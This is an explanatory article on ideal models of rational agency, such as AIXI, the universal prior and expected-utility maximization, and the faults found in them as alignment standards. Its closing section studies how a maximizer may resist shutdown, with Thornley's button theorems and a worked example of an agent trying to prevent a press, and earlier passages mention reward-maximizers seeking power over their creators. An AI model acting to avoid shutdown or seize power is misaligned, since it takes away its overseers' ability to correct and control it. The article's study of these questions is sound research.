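# Ideal models of rational agency as standards for AI alignment, and the faults found in them

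## What the ideal agents are and why alignment research uses them

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a mathematically defined decision-maker that serves as a standard of rationality, whether or not anyone could build it. Economists and statisticians first described a rational agent as one that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best average outcome. Computer scientists later added a rule for setting the initial probabilities, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter combined these ideas in a single agent, AIXI. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, adopted this model early and still uses it in much of its theoretical work.

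These ideal models have faults that matter for alignment, meaning features that make an agent exploitable or unsafe even when it works exactly as defined. Programming errors and limited computing power do not count as faults in this sense.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment is a rule that maps a history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation and reward. Together, a policy and an environment give every possible history a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive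 actions and of the observations and rewards that follow them.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates what it calls "dualistic" agents with the example of a man named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and nothing in the game can reach into his head.

Much of machine learning assumes that only the present state matters for what comes next, or that the agent can always recover from a mistake. The ideal agents don't rely on either assumption, so the whole history may affect what comes next and a mistake may be permanent. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that developers increasingly deploy AI agents in settings where the usual assumptions fail, which is one reason for studying the general case.

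Rewards arrive over time, and the agent needs some way to add them up. The common device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Ebtekar and Cohen define the value of a policy as the expected size of

(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …).

The factor in front scales the sum so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 received now contributes 0.1, and the same reward ten steps later contributes about 0.035. The designer has to choose γ, which sets how far ahead the agent looks, because rationality does not determine it.

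### Utility

Reward is one way to tell an agent what to aim for. Utility is a more general notion that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one action yields a utility of 5 for certain, and another yields 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The second has an expected utility of 6, so an expected-utility maximizer chooses it. Any caution about risk must already be reflected in the utilities, because the averaging adds none. The usual defence of this rule is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, restated in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026). It says that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function.

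AIXI in its original form handles only one kind of utility function, a discounted sum of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the definition to any continuous utility function over histories, which are the sequences of the agent's inputs and outputs. Part of their motive is alignment. An agent that maximizes a reward signal would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose, so a designer may want to specify the goal directly. Even the wider class scores only histories, so a goal about something the agent never observes, such as the number of people who fall ill on another continent, still needs a proxy.

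### Learning from a set of hypotheses

An agent that knew its environment could compute the best policy outright. One that does not know it needs a hypothesis class, the set of possible environments or data sources to which it gives positive probability. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), its prior probability, and each assigns its own probability ν(x) to any string of data x. The agent predicts with the weighted average of them all, the Bayesian mixture ξ (the Greek letter xi):

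ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), where the sum runs over every hypothesis ν in the class.

Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and we have three hypotheses about it: it always prints 1, it flips a fair coin for each digit, or it alternates, starting with 1. We give these hypotheses weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mixture's probability that the first digit is 1 is then 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1, or 3/4. If the device prints a 1, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of a 1 under that hypothesis and divides by 3/4. The calculation below goes one digit further.

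| Digits so far | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "fair coin" | Weight of "alternating" | Mixture's probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/6 |

The alternating hypothesis ruled out a second 1, so its weight falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, likens the process to Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. Bayes' rule also lowers the weight of hypotheses that the evidence makes less likely but does not refute. No string of digits can refute the fair coin, for example, but ten 1s in a row leave the odds at 512 to 1 against it.

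Theorists trust the mixture because, however long the data run, its total prediction loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true source from the start by at most a fixed amount. Let μ be the true source. Since ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ) · μ(x), the mixture assigns the data at least w(μ) times their true probability. Taking logarithms shows that the extra loss is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. If the device really does always print 1, the extra loss is at most two bits.

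The argument depends on μ having a positive weight, an assumption called realizability. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically work well only when this assumption holds. For example, if a device prints 110110110…, the first three digits rule out the first and last hypotheses. The fair coin then has all the weight, so the mixture predicts 1/2 forever, even though the digits follow a simple pattern.

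When an agent interacts with its environment, each hypothesis describes a whole environment that takes the agent's actions as input. Only the environment's responses count as evidence, not the agent's own actions. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value under ξ, and it explores without any instruction to do so. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 on every play, while a second has a 0.4 probability of being a machine that always pays 1 and otherwise never pays. For a single play, the first machine is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.4. With ten plays, trying the second machine once and then staying with the better of the two yields 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · 9 · 0.5 = 6.7 on average, against 5 for always playing the first. Information is worth the later reward it adds, so the policy stops exploring once further information would add none.

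### A prior for every computable world

In a narrow problem, the designer knows enough to set the weights on the hypotheses. A general agent needs a class of hypotheses broad enough to cover almost anything, and a defensible way to divide probability among them. The standard approach bases these probabilities on the length of computer programs.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Most strings are similarly incompressible, since there are far fewer short programs than there are strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least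 ten bits shorter than the string.

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, covers all computable hypotheses and gives each the weight

w(ν) = 2^−K(ν).

Every extra bit of program halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 30 bits starts with 1/1024 of the weight of one that needs 20. Their weights become equal after ten digits that the longer hypothesis predicts with certainty and the shorter one treats as coin flips. Since log₂(1/w(μ)) is K(μ), the mixture argument now bounds the total prediction loss from having to learn the truth. In bits, that loss is at most the length of the shortest program for the truth. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) relates this weighting to another description of the same prior, as the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when it is fed random bits as a program.

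Two features of the definition are somewhat more than technicalities. One is the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter program of fixed length, so complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant, which theorists often ignore. But complexity appears in the exponent of a hypothesis's weight, so a 100-bit interpreter can shift the relative weight of hypotheses by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the choice may matter in practice.

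The other feature is missing probability. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can filter out all of them. The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can therefore add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter compare treating this gap as a chance that the interaction ends, which the literature calls death, with treating it as ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a risky one gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, because the standard formula counts the missing future as zero reward. Zero is a poor outcome for an agent with positive rewards but the best available one for an agent whose rewards are all negative, and earlier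 work that Wyeth and Hutter cite found suicidal behaviour in that case.

### AIXI

AIXI is the policy that maximizes expected reward under the universal prior over environments. Hutter's formula for its action at step k, with a last step m, spells out the whole computation:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum runs over every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q. This excludes programs that disagree with the past, which is how the formula applies Bayes' rule. The bracket contains the total reward still to come. AIXI averages this total over the possible last observations and rewards, picks the best last action, and repeats both steps for each earlier action back to the present. *One Decade of Universal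 Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares the procedure to minimax search in chess. A chess program assumes the opponent's best reply, whereas AIXI averages over the responses of all programs consistent with the past.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that, as Genewein and colleagues put it, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior's weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter have proposed this same weighted average as a measure of machine intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, which is less impressive than it sounds because the measure is the same quantity AIXI is defined to maximize.

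Nobody can run AIXI. Its formula is "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when the guesses have settled. Researchers have built small approximations. The best known replaces the class of all programs with a mixture of models that use only a fixed number of the most recent steps.

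The ideals described so far also assume that an agent immediately knows everything its hypotheses imply, including the answer to any question of pure mathematics. A logical inductor is the ideal for reasoners without this ability. It gives each logical sentence a price that serves as its probability. Its defining condition, in Levine's summary, is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unlimited profit by buying and selling at those prices.

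### A forecast, a blueprint and a test case

Alignment researchers give three different reasons for studying ideal agents that cannot exist when their concern is real AI systems. A fault in the ideal means something different under each reason.

Some researchers use the ideal to forecast what capable AI will come to resemble. AIXI Labs, a new safety organization, calls AIXI "the leading mathematical model of artificial superintelligence". Genewein and colleagues use it as an upper bound on superintelligence, to complement extrapolation from today's systems. They also give a reason to expect some convergence. Pretraining rewards a language model for good prediction across an enormous range of text, which can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of the universal predictor that improves with scale. Ebtekar and Cohen point to experiments in which large neural networks favour simple solutions,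 much as the universal prior does. Levine argues from competition. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that brings it back to where it started, only poorer, so over time selection may favour agents that look like maximizers. Reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, also builds in a numerical objective from the start.

These arguments vary in strength, as their proponents acknowledge. Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI and that their case for convergence is neither complete nor conclusive. Levine warns that a system trained by reinforcement learning often does not adopt the reward function as its own goal, especially outside its training conditions. The argument from upper bounds also has a gap. Even if no agent can outscore AIXI, we can infer little from this about how an agent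 with a very high score behaves, since quite different policies may reach that score.

An ideal can also be a blueprint. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that models the world without pursuing goals in it, and lists the Bayesian approach among the plan's safety advantages. Ebtekar and Cohen modify AIXI itself. Their agent gives some probability to very large losses that never occur in the true environment, which makes it cautious about anything new, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls too low. (Their paper also uses AIXI as a forecast when it argues that theorems about AIXI are relevant to advanced agents.) A more ambitious plan is a general mathematical theory of agency, with AIXI as a first draft, in which alignment would be a theorem about the system. When the ideal is a blueprint, a fault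 in it is a design error that a faithful approximation will reproduce.

The most modest reason for using an ideal agent is that it gives researchers a precisely defined case to analyze. *unbounded analysis*, an encyclopedia-style article from the alignment community, illustrates this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play it perfectly, given unlimited computing power, by searching every line of play. It took another 47 years for a computer to beat the world champion, but Shannon already understood the problem in a way Poe had not. On this view AIXI was a turning point because with it "non-value-alignment could be pointed out in a completely pinned-down way". Critics could work out what a particular equation does instead of arguing about what a vaguely imagined superintelligence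 might do. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* also compares AIXI to a chess computer that checks every combination of moves.

Demski and Garrabrant write that they "set up AIXI as a bit of a foil" in their essay on agents that are part of the world they act in. They also describe it as an inspiration, because it shows what a full understanding of even the wrong kind of agent looks like. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI has failures people had commonly attributed to it.

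Idealizing an agent may remove the problem that researchers want to study. *unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that must decide whether to trust a successor it has designed. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, the puzzle disappears, but only because the agent is now more powerful than its successor. The interesting question was how an agent can trust something at least as capable as itself.

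### What to ask of a fault

How much an alleged fault should worry anyone depends partly on whether it has been proved, argued or measured. A proof settles the matter for the agent in the theorem, but that agent may differ slightly from the one people have in mind. For example, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* concentrates on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. An argument can apply more broadly but rests on premises that someone may reject. A measurement comes from a running system, which is at best a rough copy of the ideal.

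Some faults apply only to the exact ideal. AIXI, for instance, lies outside its own hypothesis class, because the class contains only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. This argument doesn't apply to a computable approximation, though a similar one about the computation needed to simulate itself may. Other faults depend only on the maximizing or on the preference for short programs, so even fairly rough approximations have them.

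A fault can become milder or worse as a system comes closer to the ideal. An odd choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate, so its effects may fade in a better learner with more experience. A fault that comes from searching harder for reward should get worse. If Genewein and colleagues are right that scale brings trained predictors closer to the universal predictor, the second kind of fault is more dangerous, because a system can pass every test while it is still a poor approximation and fail only after it has improved.

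## Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to maximize expected utility

The forecast that capable AI will resemble an ideal agent relies heavily on an argument about exploitation. In Levine's version, competition weeds out agents that waste resources on circular trades. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a more ambitious version, in which any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. According to this argument, developers will make advanced AI too competent to accept such trades, so it will behave like an expected-utility maximizer. Bales (2023) concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this argument fails at every step, although weaker versions may succeed.

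### Four axioms and what follows from them

The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constrain how an agent ranks gambles, meaning sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
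- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when A is likely enough, and prefers B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles as the agent does. To construct the function, we assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The axioms guarantee that such a p exists. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent simple gamble. This reduces the complicated gamble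 to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best outcome is the original gamble's expected utility.

The theorem is not about trades or losses, and it does not show that any real agent satisfies the axioms. Whether real agents do is an empirical question, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, investigates in language models. The theorem also gives no reason why a capable agent would satisfy the axioms, and money-pump arguments are meant to supply one.

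### What a cycle costs

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, in each case by enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple. It pays a penny for a banana, another for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It has lost three pennies and would make the same trades again.

This pump works only on an agent that treats each trade as its last. An agent that knows it will get exactly these three offers can work backwards. It would accept the final offer, so accepting the carrot means ending up with an apple and three fewer pennies. It therefore stops at the banana, having paid one penny for something it prefers to the apple.

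In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a money pump that works despite this kind of foresight. A trader first offers to go away for a penny, leaving the agent with its apple. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a carrot for the apple, and if it refuses again, a banana for the apple. The agent would accept the banana. Knowing this, it would accept the carrot, because it prefers a carrot to a banana. Since it foresees that too, it pays the penny at the start, because it would rather keep the apple and lose a penny than have a carrot. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers. If small differences in money don't change the agent's preferences, a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars.

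The case against cycles is therefore strong, but the theorem requires more than the absence of cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C, has no cycle and still violates transitivity. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity and independence assume that the agent's preferences are complete. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a pump. As Bales explains, an agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This is odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent does reduce its risk by paying.

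A parallel argument applies to beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a predictor can lose this way if its current probabilities differ from those it expects to have after updating. If D is the largest such difference for any event, the most a bettor can be sure of winning is D/(1 + D) of the predictor's initial wealth, which is a fifth when D is 0.25. Such results constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences, so much of the case for expected utility depends on completeness.

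### When neither option is better

An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts this with someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and who may still be unable to choose after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules out such gaps.

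Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but cannot compare either with B. It starts with A and swaps it for B, since it has no preference against doing so. It then swaps B for A-minus for the same reason, and has lost a dollar. The agent's preferences do not force this loss, because they also allow it to refuse either trade.

Thornley's remedy is that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A for B, it will not accept A-minus, so it keeps the album. This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. The rule would do so only if the agent had to pass over something worse than A for something worse still. In that case every remaining option would be worse than A,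 and an agent with foresight would have taken A earlier.

In 2023 Thornley argued more generally that there are no "coherence theorems", meaning theorems on which every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. Among the theorems that people usually cite, von Neumann and Morgenstern's has no connection to exploitation, and neither does Leonard Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems cover only beliefs. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

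Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered Thornley with a proof that if nobody can money-pump an agent, its preferences contain no cycles. The proof assumes completeness, because its agent has a price for every possible switch. Thornley accepted it as a theorem but not that it leads to expected utility maximization. Shah thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since any theorem has assumptions. They largely agreed on the mathematics, and Thornley is right that the cited theorems assume completeness and that nobody has derived it from the mere absence of sure losses.

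### A pump that seems to force the loss

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump against preferential gaps. The agent holds the egg and knows that it may get up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the trading. It is cautious, meaning that it avoids any course that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. It reasons from the last offer back to the first.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Agent's choice |
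|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Album, minus a penny | Egg | Either |
| Third | Album | Egg, or album minus a penny | Accept |
| Second | Egg, minus two pennies | Album | Either |
| First | Egg, minus a penny | Egg minus two pennies, or album | Accept |

The agent pays a penny at the first offer, although refusing all four would have left it with the egg for nothing.

Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent that has refused the album will not then accept the album minus a penny, and one that has refused to pay one penny will not then pay two, so it is safe to refuse the first offer. Gustafsson concedes that a similar rule, sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it, would defeat the argument for completeness if rationality required following it. The objection is that by the fourth offer the earlier ones are no longer available, and a rational agent has no reason to let them influence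 its choice. This has some force as a claim about rationality but much less as a prediction about AI, because a developer can build an agent that remembers what it has turned down and chooses accordingly. Bales nevertheless suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds even when the aim is to model AI behaviour, but gives no argument for this.

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that a trader can swap goods the agent can't compare in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. If this established completeness, the complete class theorem would be the theorem that Thornley said did not exist. The reply works against an agent that accepts any swap when it has no preference, but an agent with Thornley's rule would refuse the swap that completes the loss.

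Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that neither maximizes expected utility nor follows dominated strategies. A rock would not count, because it has no preferences to exploit. It is easy to construct a small example. Suppose an agent prefers one bundle of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and bananas, and more of one of them. It swaps two apples and a banana for one apple and two bananas. If we then offer it two apples alone in exchange, it refuses, because it has already turned down two apples and a banana. If it had started with one apple and two bananas, it might have accepted.

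No utility function over bundles fits all these choices. The initial swap implies that one apple and two bananas are at least as good as two apples and a banana, and so better than two apples. That would make accepting the final offer a mistake. Yet the agent never ends up with less than it could have had. This answers the logical challenge, but it doesn't show that a powerful agent of this kind would be easy to build or could compete with maximizers, which may have been Yudkowsky's real concern.

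### Whether the rule completes the preferences

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea behind Thornley's rule into a set of theorems. An agent following Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and picks any that was not, at an earlier point, strictly worse than another of those plans. Petersen proves that an agent which applies this rule while reasoning backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events affect the result. The agent's preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The proofs show that gaps in preferences do not by themselves make an agent exploitable, but they cover only finite decision problems whose structure the agent knows.

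A more serious objection is that an agent which avoids exploitation in this way may end up acting as if its preferences were complete. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments, or modify themselves, to fill the gaps. They treat such an agent as a group of subagents that each have their own preferences. Suppose there are two subagents, each with a veto. In one possible trade, the first would gain 3 units of utility and the second would lose 1. In another, the reverse would happen. The vetoes block both trades, but if the subagents agree beforehand to accept both, each gains 2. If the agent can randomize among its plans, any plan that no other plan improves on for both subagents also maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

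Thornley replied that the veto is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, and other rules avoid the waste without making the preferences complete. Wentworth raised a related objection to Petersen's theorems, that once the agent picks a plan at the start, it behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen answers that several plans were acceptable at the outset, and picking one doesn't mean the agent prefers it. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards either. If we see it walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will stop there, but we can't conclude that it preferred hay to water.

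Petersen also considers agents that discover unexpected further choices. If these choices involve no new options, the gaps remain. If they do, some gaps may close, but Petersen proves a limit on how many, at least when chance plays no part. If the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups.

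Both sides are right about the mule, and which point matters depends on what one wants the gap to achieve. Petersen's theorems show that the agent's choice of plan can stay open, but they do little to address the worry about how single-mindedly it will act once it has chosen. Wentworth therefore doubts Thornley's proposal that gaps can make an AI accept shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats giving up completeness as a safety measure, for AI that must serve several competing goals.

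Gaps in an agent's preferences cause a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin flip decided which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the agent doesn't know the result. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. That box now offers the same chances of a slightly better prize, which seems a good reason to take it. But whichever way the coin landed, the agent can't compare what is in the two boxes, so it also seems free to take either. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must take the box with the extra dollar.

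*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that there is a more general conflict. We would expect an agent that prefers one gamble to another to prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle is incompatible with independence when the agent has preference gaps among a rich enough set of outcomes. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore have to give up independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

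### How strong the pressure is

Even where exploitation is possible, avoiding it may not be worth the trouble. Bales points out that a vulnerability does harm only if someone is likely to use it. An exploiter must know about the agent's preferences and have the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation instead relies on lies, threats or better information, and even an agent with perfect preferences is vulnerable to these.

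Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that the agent could instead use to improve its understanding of, say, financial markets. Exact maximization is computationally intractable when the agent's model of the world is detailed enough. Successful institutions seem to tolerate some inconsistency for reasons like these. For example, on a board of three directors that decides by majority vote, two may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X, even though each director's own preferences are transitive. Many company boards still decide by majority vote, even though companies face fierce competition.

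Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more modest claim that agents face pressure to become coherent. An agent that notices it is wasting money has a reason to change, its developers have a reason to fix it, and more coherent competitors may outdo it. Grace expects the changed agent to resemble the original with its conflicts removed. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and will then pursue balls more effectively.

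This seems right as far as it goes, and Bales reaches a similar position: the risk of exploitation pushes AI towards approximating a maximizer, especially where that risk is serious. But neither estimates how strong the push is. Grace notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* allows that it may often be too weak to matter. The pressure also applies mostly to conflicts that make an agent waste something. An agent that loses nothing through the gaps in its preferences, because it follows a rule like Thornley's, has little reason to fill them.

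### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah objects, and Richard Ngo agrees, that we can't predict anything about what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. Even a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes expected utility if we define its utility function over whole histories, with a value of 1 if it makes exactly the twitches it does make and 0 otherwise. Bales uses the same reasoning for the agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back. If a banana now and a banana later are different outcomes, the agent may have wanted a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, which violates no axiom.

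This freedom to count outcomes as different would let any agent escape any money pump, so money-pump arguments work only if it is limited. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. That is a substantive assumption about what is reasonable to want, and it doesn't follow from the four axioms.

Grace replied that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on its behaviour. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. An observer could assume that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the assistant is really trying to save money and get a good membership, and weighs these aims inconsistently,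 it has a reason to change. Ngo accepted that this reply goes beyond behaviour, but thought it left out the main thing, an account of what it means for a real system to have such preferences.

To get predictions from the theorem, we need to assume that the utility function depends on a limited set of outcomes, which we specify without looking at what the agent does. For instance, if the agent cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with, paying three pennies to get back to the same apple is a mistake. Bales adds that the agent's probabilities need a similar constraint, since strange enough beliefs can justify any action. The triviality objection doesn't apply to AIXI, because its definition fixes both the rewards and the prior. Bales suggests looking for constraints on future AI in how developers train current systems, or in reasons to expect simple utility functions.

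Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally and don't fit any overall utility function. Even a true maximizer's behavior depends heavily on the scope of its goal. Bales gives the example of a utility function that awards 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with this goal would plausibly try to acquire resources and to survive, because both lead to more wins. An agent that cares only about winning its current game has far less reason to do either, although it satisfies the same four axioms.

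## Why an ideal maximizer may resist being shut down

The chess player that seeks survival and resources to win more games illustrates instrumental convergence, a thesis that Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. It holds that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A maximizer by definition chooses the option with the highest expected value, so if it expects to achieve more by running than by stopping, it will choose to keep running even without a survival instinct.

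A wide range of goals may give an ideal maximizer a reason to resist shutdown, but not all goals do. The suicidal variants of AIXI are an exception. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and making useful work the means to it.

Several theorems concern how common shutdown avoidance would be. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. One action shuts it down, and others lead to states it can visit repeatedly. Suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of 20 once, while another state gives 1 on every visit. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a visit at every step, the visits are worth 10, so shutting down is better. If we swap the two rewards, the visits are worth 200 and shutting down is worth 1. When the discount factor is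 close enough to 1, every reward function that makes shutdown the better choice has a swapped counterpart that makes it the worse one, and more revisitable states mean more counterparts. If training leaves all of these reward functions equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

The weak point is the assumption about training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Trained models pick up general features of situations, so they don't behave in new states as if their reward function had been picked at random from all those that fit the old ones. A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), makes a related objection to the earlier theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing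 what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about what the agent will do with its actual values.

### Three theorems about a button

Another approach is to ask what an agent will do given its preferences, whatever they are. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions affect only the probability of a press. The first theorem makes six assumptions:

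- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- It looks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to influence the button.
- When it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive.
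- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Thornley proves that an agent meeting these conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the prospect in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the prospect in which someone presses the button. By the third and fourth assumptions, the three actions differ for the agent only in the probabilities they produce. The sixth then determines whether it wants those probabilities higher or lower.

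For example, suppose an agent expects to discover ten more facts if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 50% if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent can expect 9 discoveries if it tries to prevent a press, compared with 5 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it tries to cause a press, so it tries to prevent one. Any expected-utility maximizer that plans ahead satisfies all the assumptions except perhaps the third, which concerns what it values.

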